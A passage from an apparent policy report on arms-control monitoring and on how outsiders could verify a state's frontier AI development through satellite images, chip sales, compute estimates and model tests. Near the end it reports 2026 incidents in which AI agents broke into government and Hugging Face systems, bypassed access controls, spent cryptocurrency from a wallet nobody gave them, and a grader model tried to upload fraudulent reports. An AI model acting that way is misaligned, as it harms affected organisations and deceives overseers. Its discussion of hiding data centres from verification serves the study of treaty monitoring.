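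The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used the opposition group's information to find both places and bought satellite images of them. In December it reported that Arak appeared to be a plant for producing heavy water, which some reactors use. The opposition group had called Natanz a factory for reactor fuel, but the institute thought this unlikely and, judging by the buildings, expected a plant for enriching uranium in gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactors and, at higher concentrations, for bombs.

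At that point Iran did not have to let inspectors in. Its safeguards agreement required access to a new facility only from six months before nuclear material arrived, and Iran had refused a newer rule requiring it to report plans earlier. The IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had arranged a visit for December, but Iran cancelled it.

He finally reached Natanz in February 2003 and confirmed the institute's reading. A pilot plant was nearly ready to run, and a much larger one was under construction. A US official told the Arms Control Association that agency staff were surprised by how far the work had got (Arms Control Association's *IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program*). According to a media report cited by Wisconsin Project (2003), the visitors also assessed the capacity of the centrifuges, which a satellite cannot measure. They concluded that each might do 12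 to 14 units of enrichment work a year, when Iran had indicated six or seven.

Later that year inspectors wiped surfaces at Natanz with cloths, and laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium on the cloths. Iran had said it had not enriched any uranium. It blamed contaminated parts bought abroad, and the IAEA later found that this explained much of the material. But in October 2003 Iran also admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran, which it should have reported. The inspectors found the undeclared work after outside groups had found the building.

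The IAEA probably knew about Natanz before the exiles went public, contrary to the usual account that they discovered the site. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis, who later helped find China's missile silos, pointed to reporting that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates around June 2002. Agency staff were already studying commercial satellite images when the exiles made their announcement. Lewis believed that someone had leaked the information to the exiles and that they had garbled it.

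Publicity still seems to have helped. The IAEA can't easily confront a government with another country's secret intelligence. According to the agency's June 2003 account, ElBaradei asked Iran's vice-president about the two sites in September 2002 on the basis of the August press reports. The vice-president agreed to a visit. Nothing public suggests that the agency had raised Natanz with Iran in the two months or so before the press conference. So the exiles let inspectors ask about the sites openly, and the institute made it harder for Iran to claim that Natanz was a fuel factory.

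Because Iran already had a safeguards agreement, the IAEA could demand an explanation and send inspectors to check it. When the Monitor publishes evidence about a minefield, there is no equivalent body to follow it up.

### The BioWeapons Monitor

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon but has no inspectorate. Governments spent more than six years negotiating one before the talks collapsed in 2001. NTI, which researches nuclear and biological threats, says inspection would be hard partly because any country with a developed drug industry could make the weapons. The parties exchange yearly declarations about laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, but by October 2010 only 70 of 163 had filed that year's.

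In 2010 the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of campaigners and academics, tried to fill the gap by copying the landmine model. Its *BioWeapons Monitor 2010* covered Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. *BioWeapons Monitor 2011* covered eight countries, dropping Brazil and adding Japan, South Africa, Britain, the United States and Switzerland, whose foreign ministry had asked for the country to be included. The fifth edition, *BioWeapons Monitor 2014*, covered 19 countries, including China, Russia, France, Pakistan and Ukraine.

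The early editions normally required two different sources for a controversial claim and let governments reply before publication, rules that would suit any monitor. The researchers collected laws, the locations of vaccine plants and high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and past accusations. Much of this was online in Germany and Brazil, but in India and Kenya interviews with officials and scientists often provided more information than any document. The researchers found little information in Brazil and India on biodefence, the research into protection against biological attack that could most easily hide a weapons programme.

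The researchers could count the most secure laboratories, known as BSL-4, only roughly. The 2014 edition reported 34 in operation across 12 countries, but its own list adds up to 35. That list includes one in China that had not opened and two in Japan working at a lower safety level. Without those three, it has 32 in ten countries. The researchers could not tell what anyone was doing inside. A scientist growing anthrax to test a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one growing it for a weapon, and the first edition acknowledged that the difference lay in the purpose.

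The BioWeapons Monitor's main conclusion, that there was no evidence of non-compliance in any country surveyed, therefore carries little weight. The choice of countries weakens it further. The United States accused Iran, North Korea and Syria in 2006 of breaking or flouting the ban on biological weapons, but none of the three appears in the 2010, 2011 or 2014 editions. The editors picked countries with advanced biotechnology, and by 2014 also looked for active participation in treaty meetings, which favours governments with less to hide. All 19 countries in the 2014 edition were parties to the treaty. The BioWeapons Monitor did not copy the greatest strength of the landmine reports, their coverage of states outside the treaty.

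The project also came to rely less on local researchers. The first edition relied on people in the countries concerned, and its editors called their knowledge of local politics and institutions essential. In 2014 authors based in Virginia wrote the chapters on China and Russia, and authors living outside the country concerned wrote at least four others. An employee of the State Office for Nuclear Safety, the government agency that also oversees the biological weapons ban, wrote the Czech chapter.

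The 2014 editors expected to publish the BioWeapons Monitor every year, but their edition seems to have been the last. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's homepage advertises a "Monitor 2.0", but the project does not appear to have published a reason for stopping the original. The most likely reason is a lack of money. At most two governments paid for each edition whose funders are known, and in 2012 Norway paid alone (BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2012* (2012)). Donors may also have been less interested because the BioWeapons Monitor listed laboratories and reported no suspected breach, while the landmine report records thousands of casualties and names those responsible every year.

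The idea continued after the publication ended. *Can everyone help verify the bioweapons convention?* (Jeremias and Himmel, 2016) proposed sorting public information to produce better questions for governments, a more modest and achievable aim than assessing compliance. One of the two German researchers who wrote it had also co-written the 2014 chapter on Germany.

### Replacing verification or supplementing it

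The case for monitoring as a replacement starts with states that never joined a treaty. They don't have to admit inspectors, so the choice is between a monitor and no information at all. Monitoring is also cheap. The OPCW spends more than €70 million a year, while Norwegian People's Aid planned an edition of the Ban Monitor around its own staff and a handful of part-time consultants. And no state can veto a monitor's report, whereas Russia used its veto to end the joint body in Syria.

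Those who see monitoring only as a supplement answer that monitors cannot enter a site without permission or oblige a government to reply. Monitoring is also weakest in the countries that cause the most worry, because closed states publish little and punish people who talk. Critics can add that free reports give governments an excuse not to pay for inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention offers a small test of that claim, since its monitor lapsed after 2014 and governments still did not agree on inspections. SIPRI reports that the 2025 talks on strengthening the convention ended in procedural deadlock.

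Whether monitoring can replace verification depends on the act. It can for anything a government does openly, such as leaving a treaty, endorsing a nuclear doctrine or ordering mines from its own factories, where an inspector would have little to add. It can nearly do so for the repeated use of weapons that leave marked fragments in places where people can film. For example, it doesn't take a fact-finding mission to establish that Russia lays mines in Ukraine.

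Monitors can establish that a large construction project exists and often guess its purpose, as at Natanz, but somebody has to go inside to confirm the purpose. Access is also needed to resolve a single incident in which both sides are suspects. Samples, stock records and interviews with soldiers on both sides could settle the Thai–Cambodian case, but more photographs probably will not.

Monitoring cannot replace inspections of stockpiles or laboratory work, where the hard task is to show that something is absent. Inspectors can at least compare records with the actual stock, though Syria shows that they also fail when a government hides a warehouse. A monitor can report only that it found no evidence, which means very little if it had no way to find any.

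### The people who collect the evidence

Inspectors travel with diplomatic protection but can still be attacked, as when gunmen attacked an OPCW convoy on its way to Kafr Zeita in May 2014. A local researcher faces similar dangers without the armoured car, and still lives in the area after the inspectors fly home. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor says its work is not designed to send researchers into harm's way.

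Besides the danger of fighting, monitors risk prosecution, even when they use only public sources. Russia arrested Alexander Nikitin, a retired naval officer, in 1996 for helping the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write about nuclear waste in the Northern Fleet. He said the information was public, but courts took four years to clear him. Igor Sutyagin, a Moscow arms-control researcher, made the same defence after his arrest in 1999. He was sentenced to 15 years for treason and freed in a spy exchange in 2010. Russia has since declared Bellingcat "undesirable", so Russians who work with it can be prosecuted. China's revised counter-espionage law of 2023 covers documents and data related to national security, a much wider category than state secrets.

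The OPCW's team in Syria used only information that people had agreed to share, and did not approach potential witnesses when it judged that contact would endanger them. A monitor can adopt the same rule, though it will lose some evidence. It can also withhold its researchers' names, but then readers cannot tell who gathered the facts or what interests they have. Writing about a country from abroad, as the BioWeapons Monitor did with China and Russia, is safer still, but researchers then lose the interviews with officials and scientists that were the project's most informative source on India and Kenya.

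## What outsiders can observe of a state's frontier AI development

Outsiders can collect much of the evidence on frontier AI from abroad, because the largest systems need buildings that show up in satellite images and chips that only a few companies make. But they have no agreed rule to check that evidence against, because no treaty in force limits frontier AI development. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a system may be. Agreements that would do so are only proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Four include a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

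No treaty yet sets any of those limits, so suppose a group of governments adopts one and the United States or China stays out, as both have stayed out of all three weapons treaties. Satellite images and chip sales show what developers in that country could do, and tests of released models show some of what they have done. It is harder to establish whether a particular training run broke the limit, because that depends on how a company used its chips.

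### Finding and measuring a data centre

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a building full of them needs large machinery to remove it. That machinery is the main clue for Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the staff hear of most sites through company announcements, the press, social media and other databases. The location is often vague at first. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land with large buildings nearby, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

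From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. The researchers look for a combination of fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

They then count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The formula that follows is simple:

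*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

IT power is the electricity that the computers can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. The researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed the flow of water through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW.

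American permits are a second source. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list their number and size, the planned buildings and the owner. Grid operators also publish some of the new demand they expect. Researchers sometimes have to search in more than one state. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company built near Memphis, Tennessee, drew its first power from gas turbines over the border in Mississippi.

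Companies also volunteer figures, but these need careful reading. TechSpot reported that the researchers compared their images of Colossus 2 with Musk's statement that 110,000 "GB200" processors were running there. A GB200 contains two chips, but people in the industry often use the name for just one of them, so a literal reading may give twice the intended number of chips.

### How far to trust the estimates

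In the two cases where the researchers learned a site's true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exact. In other cases they compared their model's results with another reference, such as the power that a known number of chips would need, and the results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. But they had tuned the model on the same reference data, so this comparison overstates its accuracy. They say an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time.

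The largest errors come from misreading the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside. The best protection against such errors is using several sources. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

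In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in the database, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. By 6 November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is off by a factor of 1.4 either way, its power could be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW, so it is uncertain which site is larger. Both figures are capacities, and average use at these data centres is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

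Epoch AI compares the computing power of sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used model from 2022) that would do arithmetic at the same speed. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), it expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A year later it put the figure at 1.11 million, about a fifth lower. Because both figures come from Epoch AI, the gap probably reflects changes in construction plans and cannot show how accurate the later figure is.

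### Coverage of China and the Gulf

In late November 2026 the database held 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The researchers estimated on 3 December that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten had cited an earlier figure of 15 per cent of AI chips, so coverage has grown fast. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and most that will stay below 100 MW, though the researchers accept smaller sites outside the United States.

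| Site | Country | IT power (MW) | Thousand H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 | 818 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | United States | 946 | 1,112 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 | 1,019 | 1,240 |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | 197 | 53 | 270 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81 | 480 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 118 | 48 | 410 |

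The last column matters for anyone judging a state's AI development from satellite images. A megawatt at Abilene provides more than four times as much computing as a megawatt at Wuhu because the chips differ, and satellite images cannot show which chips are in the racks.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows what outsiders can observe in China, where they have fewer permits to read. Builders began clearing the site in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. Epoch AI estimated that the first building began operating in June 2025, partly from coloured smears over its cooling fans in satellite images. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each. In March 2026 the researchers saw water vapour over some of the cooling towers, and in May they treated another building as working partly because cars were parked outside. A local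 government notice about completed construction helped them date the next building. They estimated that the whole site had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The weak point is the assumption about which chips a site uses. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the power figure barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW (*AI data centers updates*). Epoch AI had assumed that the site ran only Huawei's Ascend 910C, but revised this to a mix that included older Huawei chips and many of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. A monitor that had used the first figure to accuse China of breaking a limit would have had to withdraw the accusation.

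Nobody knows how many other sites in China belong in the database. The city of Ulanqab alone has about 89 data centres, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans a one-gigawatt site there, according to the trade outlet Forkast. Many of the 89 probably store ordinary data.

The Gulf states have announced very large projects, including a campus in Abu Dhabi that its backers hope will reach five gigawatts. No Gulf site is among the five largest in the database by current power, current compute or planned size. The researchers add a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

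Some AI development takes place outside the developer's own country. Chinese companies, for example, rent and build computing capacity in South-East Asia, a region that includes the world's fifth-largest site by power, the 473 MW DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. A site's owner may also not be its user. Amazon owns New Carlisle, but Anthropic uses it, and the researchers mark some of the users they name as speculative.

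Other analysts would struggle to repeat some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists, whose analysts supply the Ban Monitor's warhead counts, points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. The main alternative, a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying customers.

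### Counting chips

The alternative is to estimate how many chips a country has obtained. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up four sources.

| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
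| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports have the narrowest range because listed companies must report their sales, and their quarterly accounts can show when supply changed. Nvidia, for example, reported that it sold no H20 chips in China between May and July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Smuggling has the widest range relative to its size, with a high figure about seven times the low one. The evidence comes from indictments and press investigations, and a single case can move the total. ChinaTalk's simulated estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

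Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher central estimate than ChinaTalk for smuggling through 2025, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Documented cases account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The two studies are closer on the total inside China, with ChinaTalk's figures implying about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's about two million. But they are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI's data.

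For comparison, a reader of the article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If the speaker was counting 16-bit arithmetic, which is usual in Chinese totals, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. The match with these estimates is encouraging, though a government that wanted to mislead outsiders could publish a false figure.

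### From chips to training compute

A treaty limit would probably apply to the compute that goes into a single model, so the monitor has to turn a number of chips into a number of operations:

*training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the average chip achieves over the run. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, running at 30 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

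*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

An outsider would know neither the chip count nor the utilisation exactly. In the table, the chip count varies by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, which is the error the data-centre researchers give for power, and utilisation ranges from 20 to 50 per cent.

| Chips | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
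| 70,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 140,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

The evidence therefore supports a range from about 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range assumes that the length of the run is known and that the whole site worked on one model. If the company used half of the chips to answer customers' queries, every figure in the table halves, and if it trained nothing there, the training compute was zero. The top of the range is much more certain than the bottom, because the company cannot use more chips than it has.

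Published training runs suggest that 30 per cent is a sensible middle value. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second method needs no information about hardware, because training takes roughly six operations for every active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 10 per cent, though both rely on the company's own figures.

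An estimate of training compute can be too low if the reported training time covers only part of the run, as it did for Meta's Llama 3. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's record of 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, that gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Meta's own total for the model was 3.8 × 10²⁵. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ when applied to the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported separately.

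Chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. The data-centre researchers publish the 8-bit peak speed, but the 30 per cent that fits DeepSeek and Meta is a share of the 16-bit peak speed. Applying it to the published figure for Horinger, 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, would give 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, whereas about 1.9 × 10²⁶ is a better estimate.

### Could a state hide a large data centre?

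The formula also gives the size of the site a treaty monitor would need to find. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. For a 90-day run at 30 per cent utilisation, the proposed limits correspond to sites of very different sizes.

| Treaty limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
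| 10²⁴ | 430 | 0.6 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 6 MW | Not reliably |
| 10²⁷ | 430,000 | 640 MW | Yes, unless the state hides it well |

A developer that could wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips.

The last column relies on Koopmanschap and Barten, who conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller used in hotels and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The threshold rests on a single test, in which a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.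 Smaller sites may be findable with more effort or with secret intelligence.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also estimate an upper limit from chip sales. The world has 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster of a million would rival Colossus 2, so this limit rules out very little. The world total is an estimate based on financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

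Teague and colleagues examined in detail whether a cluster could be hidden on the seabed. Submarine cables already carry several times the power needed, and the sea would cool the chips, but maintenance would be an obstacle. Meta's cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in its 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians fix many faults by hand, for example by unplugging a network connector and plugging it back in. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. A state could install large numbers of spares instead, at great cost and with long delays. The largest fully submerged module with a published power figure, Microsoft's Natick, drew 0.24 MW, about 1/600 of what such a cluster would need.

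If a state built an undersea data center, outsiders would be unlikely to see its heat from space and would struggle to tell its noise from other sounds in the sea. They would have the best chance of detecting it during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build submarine hulls, the nearest equivalent to the pressure vessels it would need, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay its power cables. Those ships normally broadcast their positions. The paper concludes that a state with something to hide would more likely choose an underground site or a building disguised as another industry.

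An AI data centre can be disguised because it has a lot in common with other large electricity users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates satellites as ready to use now for spotting construction, but unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images can show whether a site is running. The company SatVu demonstrated this in January 2026 with a thermal image of a campus in Rockdale, Texas, that showed heat from the cooling systems and transformers. The campus was a bitcoin mine (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*), but someone who did not already know that would have had trouble telling it from an AI site.

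A data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' public statements and private records could also expose hidden sites. They warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller clusters, which would weaken every method that relies on finding a single large building.

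### Testing the models themselves

Released models are the strongest evidence of what a country's developers have achieved, because outsiders can examine them directly. In this respect, China would be easier to monitor than the United States, because many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so testers depend on the company's terms and cannot be sure that the model stays the same from week to week.

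Government institutes already test AI models from other countries. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so the company could not interfere. The best American model did better on almost every set, and solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. The Commerce Department also administers the export controls on chips to China, so it had an interest in finding a gap. Tests by a third government are therefore a useful check, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026.

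A tester can express the gap between a Chinese model and American models in months by finding when an American model first reached the same score. If that happened eight months earlier, the Chinese model is about eight months behind on that task. The lag varies by task, and a developer can make it look shorter by training on questions that resemble the test.

Most other errors make a country look weaker than it is. Testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out a model's full ability, and developers may keep a better model for their own use or for the state. A test result is therefore a minimum estimate of the country's capability. It is also poor evidence of training compute, because a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers and reach a high score with far fewer operations. A monitor that saw a sudden jump in capability would have reason to look for a large new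 data centre but could not conclude that one existed.

### Papers, staff and money

Research papers can supply the numbers that the formula needs, as DeepSeek's did, but they can also contain claims that outsiders have to test. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares such claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and a leaked transcript of detailed remarks about DeepSeek's hardware. A false claim of this kind would help a government that wanted to show that export controls had failed, so a monitor should treat boasts about domestic chips as cautiously as denials.

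Spending is hard to hide in a country with listed companies. The data-centre researchers estimate that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, Colossus 2 cost roughly $36 billion. Sums like this appear in company accounts. By early 2026, investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But accounts seldom separate the cost of training new models from that of running existing ones. Huawei publishes annual results but is not listed, and a ministry's budget might not show such spending at all.

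Hiring is the weakest of these signals, partly because smaller sites need few staff. Job advertisements can show that a company is staffing a new site. A monitor could also track where well-known researchers work, but only two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment.

An absence of papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to a secret programme. He was right, and he noticed the gap because he knew the field well enough to see who had stopped publishing. Monitors of Chinese or American AI would need to know the literature as well as he did, and they would find a drop in publication harder to interpret, because companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

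## What an independent AI monitor would miss, and how one could be built

A monitor that relies on satellite images, chip sales and tests of released models cannot see most of what happens inside a country's data centres. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents help show what an outside monitor could have known, and when.

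### What the outside view leaves out

The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' queries or run experiments, and the building looks the same in each case. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, conclude that even spying and hacking, which a non-governmental group cannot do, are unlikely to give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of a rival's computing.

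A developer could also split one training run across several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this would reduce efficiency only slightly. At the utilisation used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days takes about 43,000 H100 chips and 64 MW. One site of that size is easy to find, but satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 MW, so they could miss eight sites of 8 MW each. Splitting the run does not reduce the number of chips, so records of chip sales would be the better clue.

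Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given performance. Suppose developers learn each year to reach the same performance with a third of the computing. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the site needed to train it would shrink from 64 MW to about 7 MW. A monitor still looking for 64 MW sites would miss the smaller site, and a treaty limit fixed in FLOP would permit the training run.

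Outsiders cannot test unreleased models unless the developer shares them. AI systems also do some of the research that goes into new models, but the only figures for how much they do come from the laboratories, which decide what to count. This gap makes the others worse, because automated research could speed up the gains in algorithms without any new building or product for outsiders to notice.

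### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

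| Date in 2026 | Event | What an outside monitor could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaches the Medicare portal | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | That it happened, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | The attacker, once OpenAI said so |
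| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach | Nothing |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | Nothing |
| Late September | Australia's prime minister announces the breach | The breach and the company behind it |
| 23 November | The government publishes its correspondence | How long each step took |

The email went to an inbox for public tips, and nobody at the agency, Services Australia, noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

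Up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. Outside pressure could have shortened that period only by making the company watch its agents more closely. OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days or more. Kwon said it had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had since learned to report sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that by then OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

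Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems and had a reason to disclose it, so the public learned of it within days. But outsiders, like landmine researchers, knew what had happened before they knew who did it, and the evidence needed to identify the attacker was on OpenAI's servers.

### How many incidents there were

By mid-October, OpenAI's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most had taken place in May or June, but the company found or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, *Fortune*). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it.

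California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than outside researchers had found. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports the suit's claim that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 incidents. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard of about a third. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations.

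The capture-recapture method described earlier for casualties could give a better estimate of total incidents. OpenAI searches its own logs and website operators can search theirs, so the two would find incidents in different ways. Suppose OpenAI's list had 80 incidents and the operators' list had 20, with 16 on both. The estimated total would be 80 × 20 / 16, or 100. The operators would have to finish their list before OpenAI notified them, because otherwise each notice would add to the overlap and make OpenAI's list look more complete than it was.

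No outsider could repeat OpenAI's own search. In the week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI models do much of the reading, and they can fail. In the most recent incident that Forlini describes, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

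These were a company's failures, and nobody has accused a government of ordering them, but they still matter for monitoring states. OpenAI took months to come forward, even with customers, regulators and a share sale to think about. A military laboratory that made the same mistake in secret would have had much less reason to email the victim.

### Verification with the state's consent

Closing most of these gaps would require a state to give outsiders access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and his co-authors, sets out four things for inspectors to check: whether a developer trained its models as declared, whether those models pass the required tests, whether the declared work accounts for all the activity at its known data centres, and whether anyone has hidden a data centre. A monitor without access can help only with the last of these, and even there the paper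 treats satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods.

| Method | What it needs from the state under scrutiny | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, filings, chip sales | Nothing | In use |
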